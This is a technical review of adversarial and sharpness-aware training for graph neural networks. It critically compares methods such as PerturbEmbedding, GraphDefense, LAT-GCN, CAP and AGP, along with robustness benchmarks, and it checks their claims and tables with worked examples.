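*Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also applies SAM to models that classify whole graphs, in a setting where several organisations train a shared GNN without exchanging their data. Its method, SEAL, combines SAM with a term that makes the learned representations less redundant. On COLLAB, a set of social networks, with a different mix of labels at each organisation, accuracy was 64.4% with standard federated training, 68.9% with SAM alone and 70.7% with SEAL. On a set of proteins, SAM alone added only 0.6 points, about one standard deviation. Each training round on COLLAB took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.8.

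SEAL measures sharpness in a way that rescaling the weights doesn't change, which addresses one of the main objections to SAM. Without its redundancy term, SEAL beat ordinary SAM by 1.4 points on COLLAB but trailed it by 0.6 points on IMDB-Binary. Wu and colleagues found no benefit from a scale-independent version in their experiments.

Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, use the idea of sharpness without perturbing weights. They study graphs that the model misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from the training data. A graph's robust radius is the largest change to its representation that leaves the prediction the same. They approximate it by dividing the correct class's lead over the next class by how fast that lead changes. During training, this radius shrank while training accuracy kept rising and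 test accuracy peaked and then fell.

Qiu and colleagues link the robust radius r to SAM's radius ρ by bounding how much each kind of perturbation can raise the loss and setting the two bounds equal. This gives r ≈ κρ, where κ measures how sensitive the model is to its weights relative to its inputs. The link is loose because equal upper bounds don't imply equal losses.

Their method, E2A, uses an energy score in place of the radius:

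E = −log Σ exp(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the logit for class i. A high energy means that all the logits are low, which often happens with unfamiliar data. E2A trains a generator to produce representations like those of the training graphs and shifts them towards higher energy by gradient ascent. It then fine-tunes the classifier to give the shifted representations the correct label and a normal energy.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that energy always falls as the robust radius grows. The theorem can't hold for every classifier, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but leaves the predictions and the radius unchanged. Energy may still be a useful signal in practice.

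E2A had the best result in 12 of 13 tests under distribution shift, with results averaged over three runs. On Motif, a dataset of artificial graphs, it raised accuracy from 53.5% to 78.0% in a test where the graphs were larger than those in training. On a dataset of molecules tested for activity against HIV, it raised ROC-AUC from 69.6 to 73.3.

Qiu and colleagues also report that a baseline they label SAM scored only 28.5% on the same Motif test. That baseline perturbs the representations rather than the weights, so it isn't SAM in the usual sense. Its results on familiar data (53.46, 63.86 and 69.55) are also almost identical to those of ordinary training on shifted data (53.46, 63.80 and 69.55), which looks like a copying error. The comparison is therefore not good evidence against SAM.

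## Can one kind of perturbation stand in for another?

Features, edges and weights all affect a GNN's predictions through its hidden embeddings, which are matrices with one row per node that each layer passes to the next. If perturbing the features could change the embeddings in the same way as perturbing the edges, a defender could train on perturbed features and skip the computationally intensive search over edges. Several papers propose such substitutes.

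### The algebra of one layer

Yang and colleagues start from a single layer without its nonlinearity, H = ÂXW. A change to any of the three matrices adds a term to H:

| Perturbation | New embedding | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | (Â + ΔÂ)XW | ΔÂ·XW |
| Features | Â(X + ΔX)W | Â·ΔX·W |
| Weights | ÂX(W + ΔW) | ÂX·ΔW |

In a GCN, ΔÂ has more non-zero entries than the flipped edge alone, because a flip also alters the weights of nearby edges.

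Perturbing the node features, graph structure or weights adds a matrix to H, so Yang and colleagues call all three special cases of perturbing H directly. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, trains the model on H + ΔH and limits the norm of ΔH. ΔH is either random noise or the output of a second network, a generator that learns to raise the GNN's loss. A trained generator produces each perturbation in one pass, without a new gradient search. In each round, the algorithm updates the GNN several times and the generator once. The published pseudocode moves both networks down the loss gradient, which is probably a mistake, because the generator has to move up the gradient to maximise the loss.

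This scheme doesn't cover labels, because they enter the loss without passing through H. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) therefore flips training labels directly, choosing nodes whose labels differ from their neighbours'. Training this way raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 53.8% to 66.9% when an attacker had poisoned 20% of the training labels.

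### Why the perturbations aren't interchangeable

Within one layer, every change to the edges, features or weights has a matching ΔH, but each kind of change can produce only certain values of ΔH. The perturbations are therefore not equivalent, although Yang and colleagues call them that. An edge flip can only add existing nodes to a node's average or remove them. The three-node path has three possible flips, so it has only seven altered versions. A weight change multiplies every node's averaged features by the same ΔW, so two nodes with the same averages always change by the same amount. The averaging spreads a feature change to the node's neighbours.

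On the path, the averaging matrix  has the rows (½, ½, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (0, ½, ½). Deleting edge 1–2 changes the scores from 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 to 1.0, −0.2 and −0.2, so ΔH is (0.4, −0.4, 0). A feature change (a, b, c) has the same effect only if

(a + b)/2 = 0.4, (a + b + c)/3 = −0.4 and (b + c)/2 = 0

The only solution is a = −1.2, b = 2.0 and c = −2.0. The deletion therefore corresponds to a feature change of up to 2.0 per entry, eight times the limit of 0.25 in the earlier feature attack. No weight change can reproduce the deletion, because any change to the weight would move node 3's score, which has to stay at −0.2. Adjusting the bias as well doesn't help.

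A budget for edge flips has no equivalent feature budget either. Adding edge 1–3 corresponds to a feature change of at most 0.8 per entry, while each of the two deletions needs 2.0. A feature limit of 2.0 would cover all three flips, but it would also allow almost any set of features on this graph, where the actual values range from −0.6 to 1.0.

A limit on ΔH has a similar problem. The deletion changes the embedding by a total length of about 0.57. A limit that allows this also allows all three scores to fall by 0.3, which no combination of flips can do. Training on this wider set prepares the model for changes that an attacker who can only alter edges can't make. Gosch and colleagues found that when the permitted set of edge changes was too wide, a flexible model learned to ignore each node's neighbours. An overly wide set of embedding changes could also reduce accuracy.

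With more than one layer, matching the first layer's embedding isn't enough, because the next layer uses the edges again. The table gives the scores on the path after a second round of averaging, still with a weight of 1 and no nonlinearity.

| Change | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Edge 1–2 deleted | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0) added to the first embedding | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

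The change in the last row matches the deletion exactly in the first layer, but it leaves node 2's final score at 0.2, whereas the deletion moves node 2 into the other class. Perturbing every layer could match the deletion at each one. Yang and colleagues describe PerturbEmbedding as perturbing every layer, but in their experiments with GCN and GAT they perturb only the first layer's output.

Both their random and their adversarial edge perturbations only delete edges, which is a narrower range of changes than the algebra suggests. PerturbEmbedding gave the best accuracy in 34 of their 42 comparisons, but this is no evidence that it can replace training against added edges.

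### Does training on features protect the edges?

Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, make a bolder claim, that adversarial training on features is equivalent to adversarial training on edges when the perturbation is small. Their argument removes the nonlinearity from a two-layer GCN and looks for a feature change δ with the same effect on the output as a change E to the matrix Â:

Â²(X + δ) = (Â + E)²X

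Solving for δ gives

δ = Â⁻²(Â + E)²X − X

This takes both layers into account, so it avoids the problem in the table above. But it applies only to a linear model and needs an inverse of Â, which may not exist. In a graph of two linked nodes, every entry of Â is ½, so both nodes always receive the same average. If their features are 1 and −1, both averages are 0. Deleting the edge changes the averages to 1 and −1, but no feature change can make them differ while the edge is there. The same thing happens in larger graphs when two linked nodes share all their other neighbours, because their rows of Â are then identical.

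Real graphs can have many such dependencies. Jin and colleagues list a rank of 1,060 for the adjacency matrix of Polblogs, a graph with 1,222 nodes, so the matrix has no inverse. Adding self-loops changes the rank but doesn't guarantee an inverse, as the two-node graph shows.

Even when δ exists, the argument doesn't limit its size. On the three-node path, the required inverse exists, and the formula gives δ = (10.8, −12.4, 7.6) for deleting edge 1–2. Adding δ to the features reproduces the deletion exactly, but its entries are far larger than any feature in the graph. δ would be small if E were tiny, but an attacker can't delete just a tiny part of an edge.

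The argument therefore doesn't establish equivalence, though training on feature perturbations could still help. A feature attack can make the model misclassify node 2 without matching the deletion's effect at all three nodes. Lowering every feature by 0.4 also takes node 2's score from 0.2 to −0.2, and a model that resists this may rely less on narrow margins.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Cora, training on features gave roughly a third of the benefit of training on edges. Their edge-based method, GraphDefense, combines self-training with a gradient search for a harmful adjacency matrix, whose entries may be fractional or negative. They attacked groups of 100 nodes by changing 100 edges. An ordinary GCN kept an accuracy of 40.8%, a GCN trained on features kept 51%, and a GCN trained with GraphDefense kept 69.2%.

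The two were much closer on Reddit, a much larger graph of posts, where Wang and colleagues used GraphSAGE and attacked groups of 128 nodes. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | No attack | 50 edges | 100 edges | 200 edges | 300 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 47.8 | 35.3 |
| On features | 86.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| On edges | 91.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 69.7 |

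Under attack, feature training is within about three points of edge training, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 2.3 for edge training. Wang and colleagues suggest that features work better as a substitute on Reddit because they are continuous there and discrete on Cora. The number of neighbours may also matter. Nodes have about 100 neighbours on average in their version of Reddit and four on Cora, so flipping one edge barely changes a node's neighbourhood mean on Reddit but changes it a lot on Cora. The equivalence argument depends on changes being small, so it should come closer to holding on Reddit.

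Self-training may account for part of the protection in both cases. In an appendix, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) attributes the gains reported until then from adversarial training on edges to additional tricks such as self-training. Wang and colleagues don't report a model trained on the predicted labels without perturbation. They also say that they use predicted labels on Reddit to carry the training over to the test nodes, which suggests that those nodes take part in training.

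There is even less evidence that other feature methods defend against attacks on the edges, and according to *HC-Ref* (2023) there is none for methods such as batch VAT. Weight perturbation has a similar gap, since the certificates that Wu and colleagues computed for WT-AWP improved for feature changes but hardly at all for edge changes.

### Perturbing the hidden layer as a proxy for edges

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, perturb the output of the first layer, H₁, because it already combines the features with the edges. They borrowed the idea from the perturbation of word embeddings in language models. The method, LAT-GCN, adds a regulariser R to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a constant γ:

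R = max over ζ of ‖Â(H₁ + ζ)W₂ − ÂH₁W₂‖²

Here ζ is the perturbation, W₂ is the second layer's weight matrix, and each node's row of ζ has a length of at most ε. R measures how far the perturbation can change the pre-softmax class scores. Jin and Zhang search for ζ with the Adam optimiser in each epoch, which raises the time per epoch on Cora from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds.

The proxy is weaker than it looks. H₁ cancels in the subtraction and leaves ‖ÂζW₂‖², which doesn't depend on the features, the labels or the first layer's weights. The maximum even has an exact formula. Let s be the most that W₂ can stretch a vector of length 1. Since  has no negative entries, the perturbations of neighbouring nodes reinforce one another most when they all point the same way. The worst ζ therefore gives every node the same perturbation, in the direction that W₂ stretches most, and

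R = c · ε² · s²

where c depends only on the graph and stays constant during training. With an exact search, latent adversarial training is simply a penalty on the second layer's weights, and the edges affect only its strength. Adam may find a weaker perturbation, but H₁ drops out in that case too.

This weakens one of the arguments for the method. Jin and Zhang expect perturbations of H₁ to stay close to realistic data, which earlier work on images had linked to better accuracy. But there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation chosen without reference to H₁ to stay near it. Rescaling is also a problem, since doubling W₁ and halving W₂ cuts R to a quarter without changing any prediction. The GCN's ordinary penalty on large weights discourages this, but it isn't part of R.

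A penalty on the weights can still be useful. Over 20 random splits, LAT-GCN raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 72.1% on Citeseer and from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora, but lowered it from 79.0% to 78.8% on PubMed. Jin and Zhang also tested Nettack, an attack by Zügner and colleagues that changes edges, or edges and features, to make a model misclassify one chosen node. On four citation graphs, Nettack succeeded less often against LAT-GCN than against an ordinary GCN.

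That result is limited evidence of robustness to edge attacks. Nettack chooses its changes with a simplified linear GCN, so its attacks aren't adapted to the defended model. The tests are also transductive, the setting Gosch and colleagues criticise, and the regulariser covers the test nodes during training. Jin and Zhang also didn't include the most informative baseline, an ordinary GCN with a stronger penalty on W₂.

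### Alternating weights and features

Other researchers combine perturbations instead of replacing one with another. Xue, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CAP*, want a model whose loss rises slowly when either its weights or its input features change. Ideally, each training step would find the worst pair of changes:

min over W of [ max over ΔW and ΔX of L(W + ΔW; X + ΔX, A) ]

Xue and colleagues consider that searching for the worst weight and feature perturbations jointly takes too much computation, so their method, co-adversarial perturbation (CAP), alternates between them. Training starts with ordinary epochs, because perturbations slow early learning. It then runs in cycles of F epochs, where the first F − 1 perturb the weights and the last perturbs the features, using three PGD steps each time. They tried values of F from 2 to 20. They perturb features less often because perturbed features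 may no longer resemble real nodes, and fitting them could lower accuracy on clean data. Since CAP never perturbs both in the same epoch, it doesn't train on the joint worst case.

To measure what each part contributes, they replaced either the weight epochs or the feature epochs with ordinary training. The table shows accuracy (%) for ogbn-arxiv and PubMed and ROC-AUC for ogbn-proteins, averaged over ten runs.

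| Backbone and training | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-proteins | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 71.74 ± 0.29 | 72.51 ± 0.35 | 88.14 ± 0.27 |
| GCN, weights only | 71.79 ± 0.21 | 72.72 ± 1.25 | 89.00 ± 0.38 |
| GCN, features only | 71.94 ± 0.30 | 72.05 ± 1.04 | 89.35 ± 0.44 |
| GCN, CAP | 72.12 ± 0.24 | 73.50 ± 1.16 | 89.70 ± 0.43 |
| GraphSAGE, ordinary | 71.49 ± 0.27 | 76.91 ± 1.02 | 89.32 ± 0.42 |
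| GraphSAGE, weights only | 72.31 ± 0.21 | 76.74 ± 0.41 | 89.28 ± 0.35 |
| GraphSAGE, features only | 72.30 ± 0.20 | 76.53 ± 0.93 | 89.91 ± 0.35 |
| GraphSAGE, CAP | 72.34 ± 0.22 | 77.53 ± 0.70 | 90.26 ± 0.26 |

CAP beats the better of the two single perturbations in all six cases, by 0.03 to 0.79 points. Each perturbation therefore probably contributes something the other does not, but the gains are small. The single versions may also be weaker than they could be. The features-only version, for example, perturbs the features in only one of every F epochs, whereas FLAG perturbs them in every epoch.

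CAP's lead over FLAG depends on whose figures one uses. With GraphSAGE on ogbn-products, CAP scored 79.33%, while FLAG scored 79.09% in Xue and colleagues' run and 79.36% in Kong and colleagues' earlier report. CAP's advantage is clearest with a GCN on ogbn-proteins, where FLAG lowered the score to 71.71 and CAP raised it to 73.50.

The ordinary epochs at the start of training may matter more than the combination of perturbations. In a test on PubMed with 500 epochs in total, CAP reached 89.45% accuracy with no ordinary epochs, 90.55% with 100 and 89.40% with 400. Delaying the perturbations can improve any of these methods, so a fair comparison would also start the single-perturbation methods with ordinary epochs and tune the number separately for each.

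Xue and colleagues also added random noise to the test features. FLAG was the most accurate, ahead of CAP, and both did better than ordinary training. Weight perturbation therefore doesn't fully replace feature perturbation even for random feature changes, which are much milder than an attack.

### Attacking features and edges together

Adversarial graph prompting (AGP), introduced by Zhang and colleagues in January 2026, searches for feature and edge perturbations at the same time. When both features and edges change, the embedding gains the term that each change produces alone, plus ΔÂ·ΔX·W, which appears only when both change. At each of its ten steps, the attack computes one loss on the altered graph and uses its gradients to update both perturbations. It keeps only the highest-scoring edge flips within the budget and samples whole flips at the end.

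The defence adds a vector, called a prompt, to each node's representation before every layer of the frozen, pre-trained GNN. A small network computes the prompts from the current representations. Together, the prompt networks have 2.6% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. Training minimises the loss on the attacked graph, the loss on the clean graph and the difference between the two sets of predictions.

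Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable prompts can cancel any mixture of feature and edge changes. If E is the change to the edges and à is the altered adjacency matrix with self-loops, adding the prompt −Ã⁻¹EX to a layer's input X removes the effect of E in that layer. A single prompt at the input can cancel a feature change, but edge changes need a new prompt at every layer because each layer uses the edges again.

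Like the argument in *GraphDefense*, this proof requires an inverse that may not exist. It also shows only that the right prompts exist, not that the network can find them. The ideal prompt depends on E, which the defender doesn't know. Before the first layer, the prompt network takes only each node's own features as input, so a missing edge can't affect the prompts it produces there.

The experiments use graph classification, not node classification. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a five-layer GNN, pre-trained on two million molecules, to predict molecular properties in seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the average ROC-AUC was 71.9 on clean data, 64.4 after an attack on the edges and 57.4 after an attack on both edges and node features. With AGP, the averages were 73.3, 72.4 and 68.9.

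These are large gains under attack, but none of the five methods compared with AGP uses adversarial training. The results therefore show that adversarial training helps, but not whether attacking features and edges together helps more than attacking either alone. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of AGP against feature, edge and joint attacks, and seem to have tested each only against the attack it was trained on. Testing the feature-trained version against edge attacks would have shown directly whether feature perturbations can stand in for edge perturbations during training.

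The attack on the edges is also hard to interpret for molecules, where edges represent chemical bonds. Its budget is 40% of the edges, and changing that many bonds gives a different compound, if such a compound can exist at all. The new compound's toxicity or activity may be different, in which case keeping the original label trains the model to ignore a change that matters.

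## What do direct comparisons on node classification show?

The scores in the papers that introduced GraphAT, FLAG and WT-AWP cannot be used to rank the three methods, because even an ordinary GCN's accuracy varies widely between papers. The table shows GCN accuracy on Cora in four studies.

| Study | Training labels | Test nodes | GCN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosch and colleagues | 20 per class, with test nodes absent from training | 10% | 79.9 |
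| Feng and colleagues | 20 per class | 1,000 papers | 81.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 10% of nodes | 80% | 84.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 48% or 60% of nodes | 20% | 87.3 |

More labels make the task easier, and hiding the test nodes during training makes it harder. The graph also varies slightly, since Wu and colleagues keep only Cora's largest connected component. The lowest and highest scores differ by 7.4 points, more than any gain in clean accuracy that the original papers report for GraphAT, FLAG or WT-AWP in node classification. Pooling these scores would rank an ordinary GCN (87.3%) above both GraphAT (82.5%) and WT-AWP (85.2%).

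Baselines can differ within a single paper too. Wu and colleagues measured 84.14% for the ordinary GCN in their clean tests and 83.73% in their attack tests, where they used a different software library. Both figures are averages over 200 runs. The 0.4-point gap is about 40% of WT-AWP's gain on Cora.

### Seven graphs and three backbones

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by running all the methods themselves, five times each. Three of their seven graphs are the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, where 74% to 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. In Chameleon and Squirrel, the nodes are linked Wikipedia pages, and the model sorts them into five classes by traffic. Film links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. In these last three graphs, only 22% or 23% of edges join nodes of the same class. Penn94 is a network of Facebook friendships among students,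 and the model predicts each student's reported gender. In Penn94, 47% of edges join nodes of the same class, so with only two classes, one friend's gender is little help in predicting a student's own.

The backbones were GCN, GAT and LINKX. LINKX passes each node's features and its row of the adjacency matrix through separate multilayer perceptrons, then combines the results. It doesn't average over neighbours.

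In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues perturbed features, edges, weights or hidden embeddings with the same kind of generator network that PerturbEmbedding uses, so the versions differ mainly in what they perturb. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Graph | Ordinary | Features | Edges | Weights | Hidden embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.28 ± 1.26 | 87.73 ± 0.38 | 87.44 ± 1.10 | 87.61 ± 1.17 | 87.81 ± 1.38 |
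| Citeseer | 76.68 ± 1.64 | 78.11 ± 1.39 | 78.02 ± 1.42 | 78.27 ± 1.86 | 78.63 ± 1.27 |
| PubMed | 87.38 ± 1.66 | 88.35 ± 0.56 | 87.74 ± 0.39 | 87.77 ± 0.23 | 87.90 ± 0.27 |
| Penn94 | 82.10 ± 0.34 | 82.52 ± 0.28 | 82.18 ± 0.44 | 82.47 ± 0.34 | 82.72 ± 0.37 |
| Chameleon | 64.56 ± 2.85 | 68.16 ± 1.97 | 66.45 ± 1.97 | 67.68 ± 1.52 | 68.51 ± 1.15 |
| Squirrel | 50.72 ± 0.69 | 53.68 ± 1.63 | 53.20 ± 1.93 | 51.91 ± 2.64 | 56.52 ± 1.46 |
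| Film | 29.14 ± 0.62 | 29.61 ± 0.85 | 29.63 ± 1.20 | 29.87 ± 1.76 | 29.38 ± 1.91 |

On the citation graphs, the choice between perturbing features, edges and weights hardly matters, since the scores differ by at most 0.6 points, about one standard deviation or less. The gains over ordinary training are also small, perhaps because these splits provide so many labels, as in Luo and colleagues' tests of SAM.

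The gains are larger on Chameleon and Squirrel. If the five runs are independent, the feature version's gain is a little over two standard errors on Chameleon and nearly four on Squirrel. The hidden-embedding version gains 5.8 points on Squirrel, about eight standard errors, which is the clearest result in the table. Film is just as heterophilous, but no version gains even one point there, so heterophily alone doesn't predict where perturbation helps.

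The best target to perturb also depends on the backbone. Among features, edges and weights, perturbing features works best on five of the seven graphs with the GCN and on four with GAT, but perturbing weights works best on five with LINKX. Perturbing edges works best in only two of the 21 combinations of graph and backbone. This is weak evidence against structure perturbation, because this version only deletes edges. The generator scores the existing edges, and the method removes a fixed percentage with the highest scores.

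### Random noise does about as well

The min-max objective is based on the assumption that training on the worst perturbation helps more than training on an arbitrary one. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the generator with random noise or, for edges, with random deletions. When they perturbed hidden embeddings, random noise gave the higher accuracy in 11 of the 21 combinations and adversarial noise in 10. The next table extends the comparison to the other perturbations, giving the average gain over ordinary training in percentage points, calculated from their results.

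| Perturbation | Random | Adversarial | Combinations in which random scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.96 | 14 of 21 |
| Edges | 0.64 | 0.58 | 12 of 21 |
| Weights | 0.82 | 0.82 | 9 of 21 |
| Hidden embedding | 1.19 | 1.38 | 11 of 21 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.2 points. The largest difference, for hidden embeddings, comes from one result, in which the GCN on Squirrel scored 56.5% with adversarial noise and 51.1% with random noise. Without that result, random noise has the higher average.

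Nearly every version of adversarial training helped a little, and only six of the 168 results are worse than ordinary training, all with LINKX. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training with a perturbation whose size limit is close to zero is almost the same as ordinary training. Anyone who tries enough limits will usually find one that does no harm, and Yang and colleagues don't say how they chose theirs.

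If random noise works as well as the generator's perturbations, the gains in clean accuracy come from regularisation in general, and searching for the worst case wastes computation. But a weak generator would also do no better than noise. If the code repeats the apparent mistake in the published pseudocode, the generator learns to make its perturbations easier for the GNN rather than harder. A plot of how far the generator raised the GNN's loss would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include one.

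Gradient-based searches did beat random noise in Deng and colleagues' tests on Citeseer, where every version of VAT outperformed random perturbations by at least 1.6 points with only 20 labels per class. The direction of the perturbation may matter more when labels are scarce, but nobody has tested the same generator and the same noise with different numbers of labels.

### The named methods

Yang and colleagues also ran published methods on the GCN. Their accuracies, in per cent, are below.

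| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Penn94 | Chameleon | Squirrel | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.28 | 76.68 | 87.38 | 82.10 | 64.56 | 50.72 | 29.14 |
| "VAT" (probably GraphAT) | 88.37 | 78.22 | 86.83 | 55.98 | 59.17 | 27.91 | 29.14 |
| Edge changes (Xu and colleagues) | 87.81 | 78.01 | 87.70 | 72.38 | 59.69 | 39.02 | 30.65 |
| WT-AWP | 87.97 | 76.07 | 86.28 | out of memory | 47.15 | 31.58 | 29.45 |
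| FLAG | 87.48 | 75.48 | 87.88 | out of memory | 66.49 | 50.10 | 29.23 |
| PerturbEmbedding | 88.13 | 78.63 | 87.99 | 82.98 | 68.51 | 56.52 | 30.25 |

On the citation graphs, every rival method scores within 1.6 points of ordinary training, and both FLAG and WT-AWP lower accuracy on Citeseer. FLAG's results also give little support to Kong and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial training helps most with discrete features. Cora and Citeseer both have discrete bag-of-words features, but FLAG raises accuracy by only 0.2 points on Cora and lowers it by 1.2 on Citeseer.

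The results are far worse on Chameleon and Squirrel, where WT-AWP loses 17 and 19 points respectively. The method labelled VAT scores 27.9% on Squirrel, where guessing among the five classes would give 20%, and 56.0% on Penn94, where guessing would give 50%. Only FLAG stays close to ordinary training or improves on it.

The row labeled VAT may actually be GraphAT, because Yang and colleagues list GraphAT among the methods they compare and no other row could be it. If so, GraphAT's reliance on homophily would explain the row's failure on Squirrel, where more than three-quarters of edges join different classes. This explanation doesn't apply if the label is correct, because ordinary VAT doesn't rely on homophily in this way.

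Heterophily is a less convincing explanation for the other failures. WT-AWP and training against edge changes don't require neighbours to agree, yet both lose more than ten points on Squirrel. For WT-AWP, poor settings are a more likely cause, since Yang and colleagues report no tuning for any rival method. They also cite the 2020 paper on images for WT-AWP, so they may have run plain AWP, which collapses at large radii.

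Their own generator-based versions support this reading. On Squirrel, perturbing weights with the generator gave 51.9%, while WT-AWP, which also perturbs weights, gave 31.6%. This gap of about 20 points is much larger than the 1.8-point gap between the generator's feature and weight perturbations. The implementation and its settings therefore matter more here than the kind of perturbation.

The memory failures on Penn94 are also puzzling, because FLAG and WT-AWP ran out of memory while the edge method, which should need far more, did not. FLAG's perturbation has one entry per feature of each node, and WT-AWP's is no larger than the model's weights. Xu and colleagues' original edge method searches over all pairs of nodes. Penn94 has twice as many nodes as PubMed, so Geisler and colleagues' estimate for PubMed implies that this search would need nearly 90 GB on Penn94. Either the comparison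 used a different edge method, or the code for FLAG and WT-AWP used memory wastefully.

PerturbEmbedding has the highest score on five of the seven graphs, but each of its scores is the better of two versions, random and adversarial, while each rival has only one version. Choosing the better version by test accuracy inflates the scores but barely affects the ranking. The adversarial version alone would still lead on five graphs, and the random version alone would lead on four. The lead on Squirrel depends on the choice, since the random version beats ordinary training there by only 0.4 points.

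The tables also contain smaller errors. On Film, VAT has exactly the same mean and standard deviation as ordinary training, 29.14 ± 0.62, which looks like a copying mistake. The ordinary GCN's standard deviation on PubMed is 1.66 in one table and 0.66 in another, with the same mean. PerturbEmbedding may still have a real advantage, but the comparison can't establish that GraphAT, WT-AWP or edge training fails on heterophilous graphs when properly tuned.

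### Charts but no figures under attack

Yang and colleagues also tested the robustness of all three backbones, using Metattack and PGD to change 5% of the edges in Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon. They conclude that PerturbEmbedding significantly improves robustness. They present the results in charts, with no table of accuracies, and don't discuss individual results in the text. They also don't say whether the models were retrained on the altered graph or whether the attacks targeted the defended models, both of which can greatly change the outcome.

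In a milder test, they added random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, up to 30% of the original number, and report that training with any of the random perturbations helped. But adding random edges is a poor substitute for a real attack. In Wu and colleagues' evasion tests on Cora, PGD did more than three times as much damage to an ordinary GCN as the partly random attack DICE.

Wang and colleagues' older experiment on Cora gives clearer figures for two kinds of perturbation. Training on perturbed edges protected a GCN much better than training on perturbed features. No comparison of this kind includes weight perturbation.

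### What the robustness benchmarks include

Large benchmarks do little to fill this gap because they leave out most of these methods. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) set up public leaderboards for attacks and defences on five graphs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks on four ordinary and nine defended models.

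| Comparison | Main test | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | malicious new nodes, added after training | several backbones, trained on graphs with injected nodes |
| Yang and colleagues | clean accuracy | generator-based versions, "VAT" or GraphAT, edge training, WT-AWP, FLAG |
| Ngo and colleagues | one to five changes aimed at a single node, before or after training | none |

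In Zheng and colleagues' main test, the attacker can't alter existing nodes or edges but can add new nodes, as a fraudster might open fake accounts. Their adversarial training simulates this attack. After a few rounds of ordinary training, each step injects nodes into the training graph and adjusts them with ten gradient steps to raise the loss on the real training nodes. The model then updates its weights on the enlarged graph. This method changes both features and edges, but only those of the new nodes, so it differs from GraphAT, FLAG and Xu and colleagues' method.

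It worked very well for some backbones. The table gives percentage accuracies on a citation graph of 660,000 papers before and after TDGIA, an attack that injects nodes around vulnerable parts of the graph. RobustGCN is a GCN variant that represents nodes as probability distributions, and TAGCN is a GNN that learns filters of a fixed size.

| Model | No attack | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 68.0 | 56.6 |
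| GAT, adversarially trained | 67.9 | 67.7 |
| RobustGCN | 65.9 | 62.0 |
| RobustGCN, adversarially trained | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| TAGCN, adversarially trained | 67.1 | 57.2 |

Adversarial training almost eliminates GAT's loss under attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. RobustGCN gains much less, and TAGCN still loses ten points under attack after the same training. Gosch and colleagues found that the benefit similarly depends on the backbone for edge changes. Adversarially trained versions of GAT and RobustGCN take the top two places on the benchmark's version of Cora.

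These tests are inductive, so the models can't succeed by memorising the test nodes, but the tests still favour adversarial training in two ways. The attacks target a substitute GCN that the attacker trains, not the defended model, so they aren't adaptive. The training attack also limits the features of injected nodes and the edges each can have in the same way as the test attacks, and a defender wouldn't normally know these limits. The reported error bars come from repeating each attack ten times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

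### A fairer benchmark without adversarial training

Ngo and colleagues put far more effort into tuning. They used 354,501 of their 453,461 training runs to choose settings, and tried 2,187 combinations for the GCN on each split. They tuned each model on clean validation data before attacking it, using five random splits for all but the largest graph.

Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed the share of targeted nodes misclassified under attack by between −16.4 and +19.1 points, and by 5.2 on average. In Wu and colleagues' tests, WT-AWP's lead over an ordinary GCN under attack was only 0.2 to 2.2 points, so differences in tuning could easily hide or create such a lead.

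The choice of target nodes affects results even more. Earlier studies often chose targets by how confidently the model classified them, ignoring how many neighbours they had. When Ngo and colleagues included well-connected nodes, the attacks' success rate fell by 9.8 points on average. On Cora, the three strongest attacks made models misclassify 88% of targets with one neighbour and 18% of those with fifteen. LR-BCD's usual limits rule out direct changes to nodes with one neighbour, so robust accuracy under LR-BCD doesn't measure resistance to direct attacks on the most vulnerable nodes.

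Ngo and colleagues list GraphAT, batch VAT and Xu and colleagues' method among the defences they didn't test. They exclude adversarial training because it needs the clean graph, which a defender usually lacks when an attacker has poisoned the data. That is a good reason to leave it out of the poisoning tests, but every model in the evasion tests trains on the clean graph, so they could have included adversarial training there.

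The closest method in the benchmark is NoisyGNN, which adds random noise inside the network. It resembles the random version of PerturbEmbedding, so its results give some evidence of whether such noise protects against edge attacks. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after a single edge change, averaged over the seven attacks. All targets were correctly classified before the attack. GNNGuard is a defence that down-weights or removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

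| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 36.9 | 38.9 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 45.9 | 57.4 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

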